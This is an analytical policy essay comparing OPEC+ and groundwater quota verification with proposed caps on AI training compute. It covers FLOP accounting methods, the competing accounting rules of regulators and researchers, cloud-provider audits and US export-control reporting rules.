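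Members report their production, but OPEC judges them by the average of estimates from outside organisations that it calls secondary sources. OPEC publishes both figures. For October 2026, Iraq reported 4.888 million barrels a day, while the secondary sources put its output at 4.491 million, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*.

Two years earlier, Iraq's official figure had been lower than the outside estimate. Iraq was then under pressure to make up for past overproduction, and an Iraqi official put its output for September 2024 at 3.94 million barrels a day, just under its quota of about 4 million. A Reuters survey, reported by Sky News Arabia, put output 90,000 barrels a day over the quota. By late 2026 OPEC+ was preparing to base future quotas on how much each member could produce, so a high figure had become useful to Iraq. Both times the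 official figure helped Iraq's case, though the outside figures are only estimates and the gaps don't prove that Iraq misreported.

OPEC chooses its secondary sources and can drop them. On 31 March 2022 its ministers voted to remove the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly oil-importing countries, and to add the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. S&P Global, itself a source, reported that five others would stay. One person in OPEC+ told Argus Media, also a source, that the IEA had compromised its technical analysis to fit its narrative. Others complained about its political position. The IEA had been criticising the group for doing too little about high energy prices. The agency responded in its *Statement about Oil Market Report data* that it would publish its monthly estimates of OPEC+ output.

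With seven sources, one estimate that was 350,000 barrels a day too high would raise the average by only 50,000. Averaging gives less protection against such errors if OPEC picks sources that its members like. Energy Voice reported that Rystad's chief executive said the firm was "very proud" of its selection, so it clearly valued the appointment. In February 2025 OPEC dropped Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration and added three other firms, a change that the oil newsletter MEES described as unanimous.

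The members have also disagreed about what the quotas cover. They apply to crude oil but not to condensate, a very light oil that often comes up with natural gas, or to natural gas liquids such as propane. The Bloomberg columnist Javier Blas has argued that OPEC+ figures therefore hide the true scale of supply, according to *Opec* (2025), a post on an investors' forum. A producer also gains by labelling light crude as condensate where the two are hard to tell apart. In November 2026, Iraq's oil minister claimed that the country was complying because its exports were within acceptable limits, but the quotas apply to production, including the oil that Iraq uses at home.

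Water is simpler to define, but West Basin had to settle a similar question. Some oil and aircraft companies needed to pump out contaminated groundwater, clean it and put it back. In 1984 the parties and the court amended the judgment to recognise this as a "nonconsumptive" use, which the watermaster could authorise beyond a company's normal right. The rivals who shared the water approved this change, whereas Iraq had proposed a new definition to excuse its own figures.

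### Consultants and the 2027 baselines

Ministers usually set a quota by applying a cut to a baseline. OPEC+ agreed on 30 November 2025 to set the 2027 baselines using each country's maximum sustainable capacity, as assessed by outside consultants. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the definition of this capacity as the average output that a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. Members can have the assessment repeated every year.

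Finding an assessor that everyone would accept was awkward, and the countries' baselines would not all rest on the same kind of evidence. A US firm was to assess most members, but a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, both under sanctions. For Iran, also under sanctions, the plan was to use the secondary sources' estimate of its average output from August to October 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) identifies the US firm as DeGolyer and MacNaughton of Dallas and reports that Iran ended up relying on its own data.

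Unlike output, capacity is partly a prediction, so disputes about it can't be settled by metering. The consultants OPEC hired put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day. Iraq's oil minister insisted in a letter to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. If ministers set every quota 10% below capacity, Iraq would be allowed 4.43 million barrels a day under the consultants' figure and 4.68 million under its own. At $60 a barrel, the difference would be worth about $15 million a day. UA.News reported that Baghdad wanted its capacity recognized as around 6 million, and that the IEA estimated it at 4.87 million. OPEC had dropped the IEA as untrustworthy, but the agency's estimate was within about 1% of the consultants' figure.

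Ministers met on 29 November 2026 and endorsed the assessment as the reference for the 2027 baselines, but they didn't set new production levels. According to TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027*, members that want further talks with the consultants have until the end of March. The ministers plan to decide on production levels on 6 June, or earlier if market conditions permit. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that the capacity figures would also be approved in June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, so the November endorsement may not have been final. Like Iraq, Kazakhstan believes that the consultants underestimated its capacity, Taiwan's United Daily News reported.

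Saudi Arabia's energy minister had called the new mechanism the "most transparent" way to determine production levels (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025, *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*). Yet the ministers' statement neither gave the results for each country nor named the countries that had asked for more talks (Libnanews, *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the consultants treated similar countries alike.

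### A measurer that rivals will accept

The Los Angeles pumpers and the oil exporters set up similar arrangements. They agreed on what to count, gave the measuring or checking to someone no single rival controlled, let rivals see one another's totals, and provided a way to dispute the results. Each part depends on the others. When OPEC publishes Iraq's output, Saudi Arabia can see an excess, but Iraq can still argue that exports should be counted instead. The pumpers could take such a dispute to a judge, while OPEC+ members have to negotiate until everyone accepts an outcome.

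Whether rivals accept a measurer is a useful test of its neutrality between them. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Iraq would be likely to accept a source that favoured the other. But the test doesn't reveal a bias that suits them all. Although OPEC's members disagreed about quotas, together they removed a source that had been criticising them on behalf of consumers. AI companies under a common cap might agree on an auditor who was fair between them and lenient with everyone, so the government that set the cap would also need a say in the choice.

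Publishing the results would be harder for AI companies than for pumpers. Rivals learn little from a water company's monthly total, but they might learn from a developer's training total how large its next model will be. An auditor could publish the figures after a delay, or report only whether each company stayed under the cap. The companies would then have to trust the auditor more, because they could no longer compare the figures themselves.

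### When everyone can see the excess

OPEC's members often exceed their quotas even though the excess is public. Iraq's limit in October 2026 was 4.431 million barrels a day. The secondary sources estimated that it produced 60,000 barrels a day more than that, which is 1.4% of the limit and could be an error in the estimates. Iraq itself reported production 457,000 barrels a day over the limit, or about 10%, so the excess was not a failure of detection.

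The usual remedy is a promise to produce less later. Iraq and Kazakhstan promised cuts totalling 123,000 barrels a day for September 2024 to make up for earlier overproduction. Iraq planned to produce between 3.85 and 3.9 million barrels a day that month. It then told OPEC+ that it had kept its promise, although the Reuters survey had found it above its ordinary quota. In June 2026 ministers were still stressing "full conformity and the compensation mechanism", according to their statement as published by Shana (2026), the Iranian oil ministry's news agency. As in Surat before the market opened, measurement could expose an excess, but the penalty was close to zero.

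Group totals can hide this problem. Rystad expects the 17 OPEC+ countries with quotas to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in the first quarter of 2027, against combined targets of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*. But two ongoing wars are disrupting supply, and a country that can't reach its quota complies without any restraint. A total below target therefore doesn't show whether members would keep to their limits if they were able to produce more and wanted to.

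OPEC can't easily raise the penalty, because its members can leave. Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had requested. The United Arab Emirates left in 2026, after years of seeking a higher quota, and has since raised its output to record levels. After the November meeting, Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving, according to a Reuters report summarised in Gulf News' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership after Saudi Arabia rejects higher oil quota*. Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called its position on the assessment "purely technical", according to Arab News' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership*.

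If a member can leave freely, the group can't make it accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by leaving. Hawthorne couldn't leave, because its wells were in the basin and a California court could order it to pump less. An AI company under a national cap would be in much the same position, unless it could move its training abroad. A voluntary pact between AI companies, or a treaty between states, would be more like OPEC. Members of such a pact or treaty might know exactly how much computing each had used and still be unable to punish one that would rather leave than accept the penalty.

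## How should training compute be counted?

AI developers could disagree about both how to calculate training compute and what to include. There are two standard ways to calculate the FLOP in a training run, and they often give different answers. Without an agreed accounting rule, developers can also disagree about whether to count work around the run, such as failed attempts or the generation of artificial training data.

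### From the model's design

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, it multiplies numbers by its parameters (the values that training adjusts) and adds up the results. That takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P FLOP per token in this forward pass. In training, a backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4P. The total for D training tokens is therefore

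C ≈ 6 × P × D

This is the architecture method. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, applies it to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation, which includes the extra arithmetic that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's estimate is only about 6% too low.

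The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should count only those. If such a model had a trillion parameters but used 50 billion for each token, setting P to a trillion would overstate its compute twentyfold.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but an outsider needs to know the size of the model and the amount of training data to check it, and companies often keep these secret.

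### From the chips

The hardware method needs fewer secrets. It multiplies the number of chips N, the duration of the run in seconds L, each chip's peak rate H and the average utilisation U:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7.78 million seconds. The chips would perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or about 3.1 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation.

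Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method because it varies widely. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. The same chips running for the same 90 days could therefore perform anything from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a threefold range. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission works through two examples of the hardware method using published chip-hours, and assumes a utilisation of 50% in both.

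Utilisation must also be averaged over the same period as the duration. If the chips averaged 40% utilisation while running, but faults stopped the job for a tenth of the 90 days, the average over the full 90 days is 36% and the total falls to 2.8 × 10^26.

The number format matters because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the example run would come to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer who applied that 40% to the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure, and the mistake would be easy to miss. If a run changes format partway through, the developer has to calculate the compute for each phase separately.

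The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. But they make an exception for some experimental models that use 1-bit parameters, suggesting that the 6 in the architecture formula could fall as low as 0.16. They derived that figure from how much less energy the simpler operations use, so the result is no longer a count of operations. A developer that used it could report a run of 10^26 operations as 2.7 × 10^24.

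### When chips do the same sum twice

During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often keep only some and recalculate the rest. Recalculating doesn't change the finished model, but it makes the chips do more arithmetic than the architecture formula predicts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a data centre that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may be honest and have used the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP for repeated calculations, but it could also have used them to train a second model. An inspector couldn't tell which from the total alone.

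That example is probably near the high end. According to *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019), a simple version of the technique adds at most one extra forward pass. A full extra pass raises the computation per token from 6P to 8P, or by a third. In a test reported in *SlackSwap* (2026), the memory for intermediate results was 40% of what training would otherwise need at its peak, and recalculation took 16% to 18% of the training time. An operator who attributes a 50% excess to repeated calculations should be able to show an inspector an unusually aggressive memory-saving scheme.

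Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including the repeats, while model FLOP utilisation, which developers publish more often, counts only the operations that the architecture formula predicts. If the 100,000 chips repeated every forward pass and had a hardware utilisation of 40%, their model utilisation was 30%, and using that figure lowers the total from 3.1 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out repeated calculations, so they can use the lower total.

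The choice of definition also affects whether one method can check the other. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. But a developer calculates model FLOP utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6P and dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. When the hardware formula uses this figure, the number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D again. The two estimates will therefore agree even if the developer has lied about the number of tokens, although an auditor might notice that the utilisation looked oddly low. The estimates can check each other only if utilisation is measured on the chips.

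In practice the two estimates often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 published models and found an average gap of 1.4 times, which is more than a repeated forward pass can explain. They propose averaging the two, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, below it. With any average, a developer also benefits from making one estimate too low. An enforcer would do better to investigate why the two estimates differ.

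### Four accounting rules

Even when operations can be counted exactly, someone must decide which ones count towards a model's training compute. The European Commission's guidelines are the closest thing to a legal rule on this. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Their estimate may be off by up to 30% if they document their method and assumptions.

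Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count computing that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Developers wouldn't have to track minor items in detail if these came to less than 20% of the total.

*Measuring Training Compute*, published in May 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, excludes repeated calculations and discarded versions of a model from the count. It also permits approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) reply in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such exclusions are loopholes. With a few exemptions, they would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including repeated calculations.

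| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Don't count if only the lessons are of use | Don't count | Don't count | Count |
| Synthetic data | Generating it counts, unless the data is public | Generating it doesn't count if other models could use the data | No specific rule | Generating it counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, but training a separate reward model doesn't | Counts, including the answers the model generates | No specific rule | Counts |
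| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Developers report only the best variant every six months | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Distillation (training on a teacher model's outputs) | Training the teacher doesn't count | Training the teacher doesn't count | No specific rule | Training the teacher counts |
| Reused open models | Their original training counts | Only the largest model counts if several are combined | All the training counts if the developer combines models and trains them further | Exempt, unless the developer recently released them itself |

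A made-up project shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a developer uses:

- 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train the model it releases
- 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning
- 2 × 10^24 for a teacher model to write private training text
- 6 × 10^24 to train that teacher
- 3 × 10^24 on runs it abandons
- 2 × 10^24 on repeated calculations

Erben and colleagues' rule gives a total of 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. The Commission also counts the compute the teacher used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues count everything and get 2.2 × 10^25. The Forum has no rule on synthetic data, so its total could match either of the first two.

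### Why the rules conflict

The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all want a compute count that helps predict what the finished model can do. They exclude abandoned runs because those runs leave nothing in the final model's parameters. Casper and colleagues worry more about developers gaming the count. If a developer trains several models and releases the best, they see the rejected models as part of the same search.

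The case for counting failed runs is stronger for a cap than for a reporting threshold. If failed runs don't count, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP per model could make any number of failed attempts at that size and learn from each. No one can tell in advance which runs will fail, so a regulator that wanted to stop a run at the limit would have to count every run from the start. The Commission's exemption covers research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". It isn't clear how that would apply to a company whose AI systems run the experiments and draw the lessons themselves.

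Counting compute across a whole project is also difficult, because one experiment may inform several later models. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are inevitable. They propose that developers justify each estimate and exemption in itemised reports that an auditor could inspect.

The Commission and Erben and colleagues differ most clearly on synthetic data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues compare such data to a collection of human-written text, which a developer can store and use for any model. They also point out that the compute needed per usable sample depends on how many samples the developer rejects, and that the compute used to make purchased data may be unknown. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among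 the activities that count.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. As written, the exemption seems to let a developer exclude the compute used to generate its own data by publishing the data, though its rivals could then use it too. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar loophole. They exempt free resources from other parties but suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

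Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to make much difference to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, training after the pre-training stage took about 20% of the total. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. If so, leaving out reinforcement learning would roughly halve the count for that model.

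Much of that compute goes into producing answers for the model to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11, so a rule that counted only the updates to the model would miss more than 99% of the compute. Researchers sometimes count this way. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, compares training methods by the FLOP spent on updates and leaves out generation.

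*Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware formula to calculate compute for each stage of training. The developers also counted 32 extra chips that ran another model to score answers throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. The Commission exempts the training of such helper models but doesn't mention running them, so a less careful developer might have left those chips out. For their larger model, the developers relied partly on utilisation figures from training the smaller one. That is a reasonable way to estimate compute, but an auditor would want measurements from the larger run.

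Distillation can hide some of the compute behind a capable model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of the stronger "teacher" model whose outputs had helped to train it. If a cap applied to every training run, leaving the teacher out of the student's total would do little harm, because the teacher's own run would also have to stay under the cap. The omission matters more under the EU's rules, which apply only to models on the European market. A company could keep a very large teacher to itself and sell a student whose compute count excludes the teacher's training.

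Counting methods also differ in how they treat reused models. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture of experts, the Commission would count the training behind all the reused parameters, or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models seldom adds their abilities together. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way and would revisit the rule if that happened.

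The Commission generally holds a company that modifies another's model responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on the duties of its developer. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but under a cap it would let a model's total training compute keep growing as the model passed from one company to the next. The exemption that Casper and colleagues give to free open models has the same weakness.

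Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the accounting doesn't discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. An exemption would also give a developer close to its limit a strong incentive to label a training run as safety work.

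All exemptions make enforcement harder, because a meter can't separate out the operations that the law excludes. Erben and colleagues recognise this and advise regulators who rely on the hardware method not to exclude particular techniques. For a cap, the simplest remedy would be for the developer to declare all the computation its chips performed, then list each deduction separately. An auditor could check that total against the hardware and ask for evidence for each deduction.

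### Is FLOP still worth counting?

Some critics doubt that counting training FLOP will remain useful for long. Erben and colleagues discuss objections by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Better algorithms weaken the link further. At the nine-month doubling rate given earlier, a cap would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level within three years to hold capability steady.

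Ord adds that a developer can make a finished model more capable by using more compute on each task, which is called inference. According to estimates he cites, tenfold more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. The training cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not count the added inference.

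Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Extra inference helps large models too, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones trained with a lot of compute. The gains from inference also tend to level off, although developers keep finding ways to extend them. He suggests setting a lower threshold for models built to use a lot of inference, which would make the rule more complicated, or relying more on tests of what a model can do.

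The Commission can also adjust the EU's threshold, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute falls below the line. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. Reviews can raise a threshold as well as lower it. Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the EU's to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover more models than the regulator could examine. If a threshold were used as a cap on training compute, developers would probably resist each cut.

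Another answer is to limit a company's total computing instead of the size of each run. The total would include inference, failed runs and teacher models, provided they ran on chips the company owned or rented. This would end most disputes over which computing belongs to which model. But the total would also include the computing used to serve customers, so a company with a popular product could reach the limit without training anything new. To prevent that, the rule would have to separate computing for customers from computing for research, which brings back the labelling problem of an allocation rule.

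## What can a cloud provider's records show?

Whichever accounting rule applies, an auditor needs figures from a source other than the developer. If the developer rents its chips, the compute provider has some of these figures, because it has to track how many chips each customer holds, and for how long, to bill them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these records to enforce rules on AI. It compares compute providers to banks, which must by law identify their customers, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones. A provider could likewise record how much computing each large customer uses and check it against what the customer tells the regulator. If a customer broke the rules, the provider could cut off its access to chips. The scheme would cover only customers with enough chips to develop or run the most advanced models.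 A regulator could reach several developers through each provider.

### What providers record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they collect. Four kinds of record bear on a training declaration:

| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allotted and hours billed | The type and number of chips, the dates and the chip-hours | Whether the chips were busy |
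| Power use | Whether the chips were working or idle | The exact FLOP, because power doesn't rise in proportion to arithmetic |
| Network traffic | Which machines worked together, and how much data went in and out | What the data was |
| Activity readings from the chips | Utilisation, and so an estimate of the FLOP | Which operations count under the accounting rule |

Providers generally collect the first three already, and some collect the fourth. The billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify. They also give an upper limit on the FLOP the customer could have performed, which is the chip-hours multiplied by the chips' peak rate.

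None of these records shows which model a job trained or what data it used. Providers avoid looking at their customers' code and data, and customers would object if they did. A provider therefore can't confirm that a developer counted all the computing used for a model, or that a job labelled as safety research really was. Heim and colleagues hoped that security features in newer chips would eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

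A provider can reasonably guess whether a job is training or inference. In 2024, pre-training a leading model kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little internet traffic. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, it identified which of ten model designs a job was using with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field had mostly tested such software on jobs they ran themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even with 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and each mistake could lead to a false accusation.

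Telling training from inference has probably become harder since then, because a growing part of training consists of generating answers for reinforcement learning, which is computationally the same as inference. A provider might still notice that few of the answers left the data centre, but it would have to infer from this that they were used for training.

Some data centre operators can show much less, because they rent out only space and electricity to tenants that bring their own servers. They can usually meter a tenant's power, but they have no reason to log the tenant's computing jobs. A legal advisory on Mondaq notes that such operators may have assumed that US export controls didn't concern them. It advises them to find out which chips they host, who owns them, and who uses them for what purpose.

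### One customer's half-year report

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into a procedure, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS might, for example, let a foreign provider buy American chips only if it sold no more than a fixed amount of computing to customers outside the United States. The audit has four steps:

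1. The provider gathers its records of chips allotted and its billing or usage records, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds readings of utilisation or power if it has them.
2. For each customer, it calculates FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips, which is the hardware formula again. If it has no measurement of utilisation, it assumes a standard figure or estimates the FLOP from power use.
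3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares them with the total chip-hours billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the billing and utilisation records as evidence.

To limit the burden, Avellar and Grunewald suggest covering only customers that use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, in countries where a forbidden use is more likely.

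Suppose that a customer rents Nvidia H100s from January to June and runs three jobs. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, the provider's calculation would look like this:

| Job | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60 | 14.4 million | 40%, measured | 2.05 × 10^25 |
| B | 2,000 | 150 | 7.2 million | 10%, measured | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 2.4 million | 40%, assumed | 3.4 × 10^24 |
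| Total | | | 24 million | | 2.65 × 10^25 |

The provider billed the customer for 25.2 million chip-hours, which is 1.2 million, or about 5%, more than the jobs account for. The customer may have reserved chips and left them idle, and an accountant might accept a gap of that size. But at 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours would amount to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so they could hide a training run well over the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

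The report's usefulness depends on the limit. The bill alone shows that the customer could have performed at most 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so no run that used only these chips reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic the maximum would be twice as high, and the bill could not rule out a run that reached the threshold. The provider therefore has to know the number format or assume the faster one.

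The EU's threshold of 10^25 applies to each model, and the report doesn't show how many models the customer trained. If job A produced one model, that model is over the threshold. If the customer instead trained three models in turn on the same chips, with equal compute for each, every model took about 6.8 × 10^24 and none is over the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose that the developer declare how it divided its computing, so that the provider could check the declaration against its records. The provider could confirm that the parts added up to the right total, but it often couldn't verify the split between models.

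The 40% utilisation assumed for job C could also be well off, and even measured utilisation can be misleading. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100% when the chip is doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. A provider that put 100% into the formula would report 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP for job A, two and a half times the true amount.

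The provider performs all four steps of what Avellar and Grunewald call an audit. Step 3 compares the provider's job records with its bills, so it would catch a careless error but not a customer missing from both. BIS or an outside auditor sees only what the provider submits. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated company could get around it. They also concede that most of their proposed checks depend to some degree on trusting the company that supplies the documents.

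Two reports a year would also come too late to stop a run. A cluster the size of job A's can reach a cap of 10^24 in about three days, but if the job began on 1 January, the authority would find out in July at the earliest. It could still fine the developer, but the model would have existed for months. Heim and colleagues, like the UN board, would have the provider check that the developer had notified the government before the provider allots the chips.

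### American attempts to require reports

The US government has tried several times to obtain reports from providers or developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any dealings with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge would have included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by avoiding the facts. But the proposal left out American customers, which include most of the leading developers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department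 of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted.

BIS proposed a second rule in September 2024, this time aimed mainly at developers. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would also have had to report any computing cluster with a peak rate above 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

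The proposed rule would have required a provider with a large cluster to report the cluster, but did not specifically require it to report how much computing each customer used. The rule also set out no routine check on developers' figures, although the Defense Production Act, the law it relied on, allows the government to inspect a company's books and premises. BIS had already collected similar information once, in a mandatory survey in January 2024. The rule lost its main basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which it was meant to carry out. BIS seems to have neither completed the rule nor formally withdrawn it.

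The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the caps could rise if cloud providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The rule that rescinded it, which took effect on 19 November 2026, makes providers learn more about some of their customers. Its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy, rather than to limit training. Under its main condition, described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide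 more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppliers must therefore ask data centres about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign under the rule, and Katten adds that the government will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may also need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

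The new threshold limits capacity at any one time, not the amount of computing over a period. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than nine times the cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A provider can follow the rule without calculating how many FLOP a customer used.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's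 New 50% China Rule*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

None of these American measures currently requires a provider to report how much compute a customer uses for training. Malaysia may soon collect some of the evidence that would help estimate this. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

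### The provider's own interest

A provider that rents chips to an unrelated developer is a useful second source of evidence on computing use, because the provider wants payment for every hour and the developer will dispute hours it didn't receive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, job A would cost the developer $28.8 million. To keep the job out of its report, the provider would have to give up that money or disguise it in its accounts, where a financial auditor or the tax authorities might find it.

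Even an unrelated provider isn't neutral, because a limit on training reduces its sales and a large customer could threaten to switch providers. Suppliers have allegedly deceived inspectors before. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers, with serial-number stickers attached, in place of machines that had already left for China.

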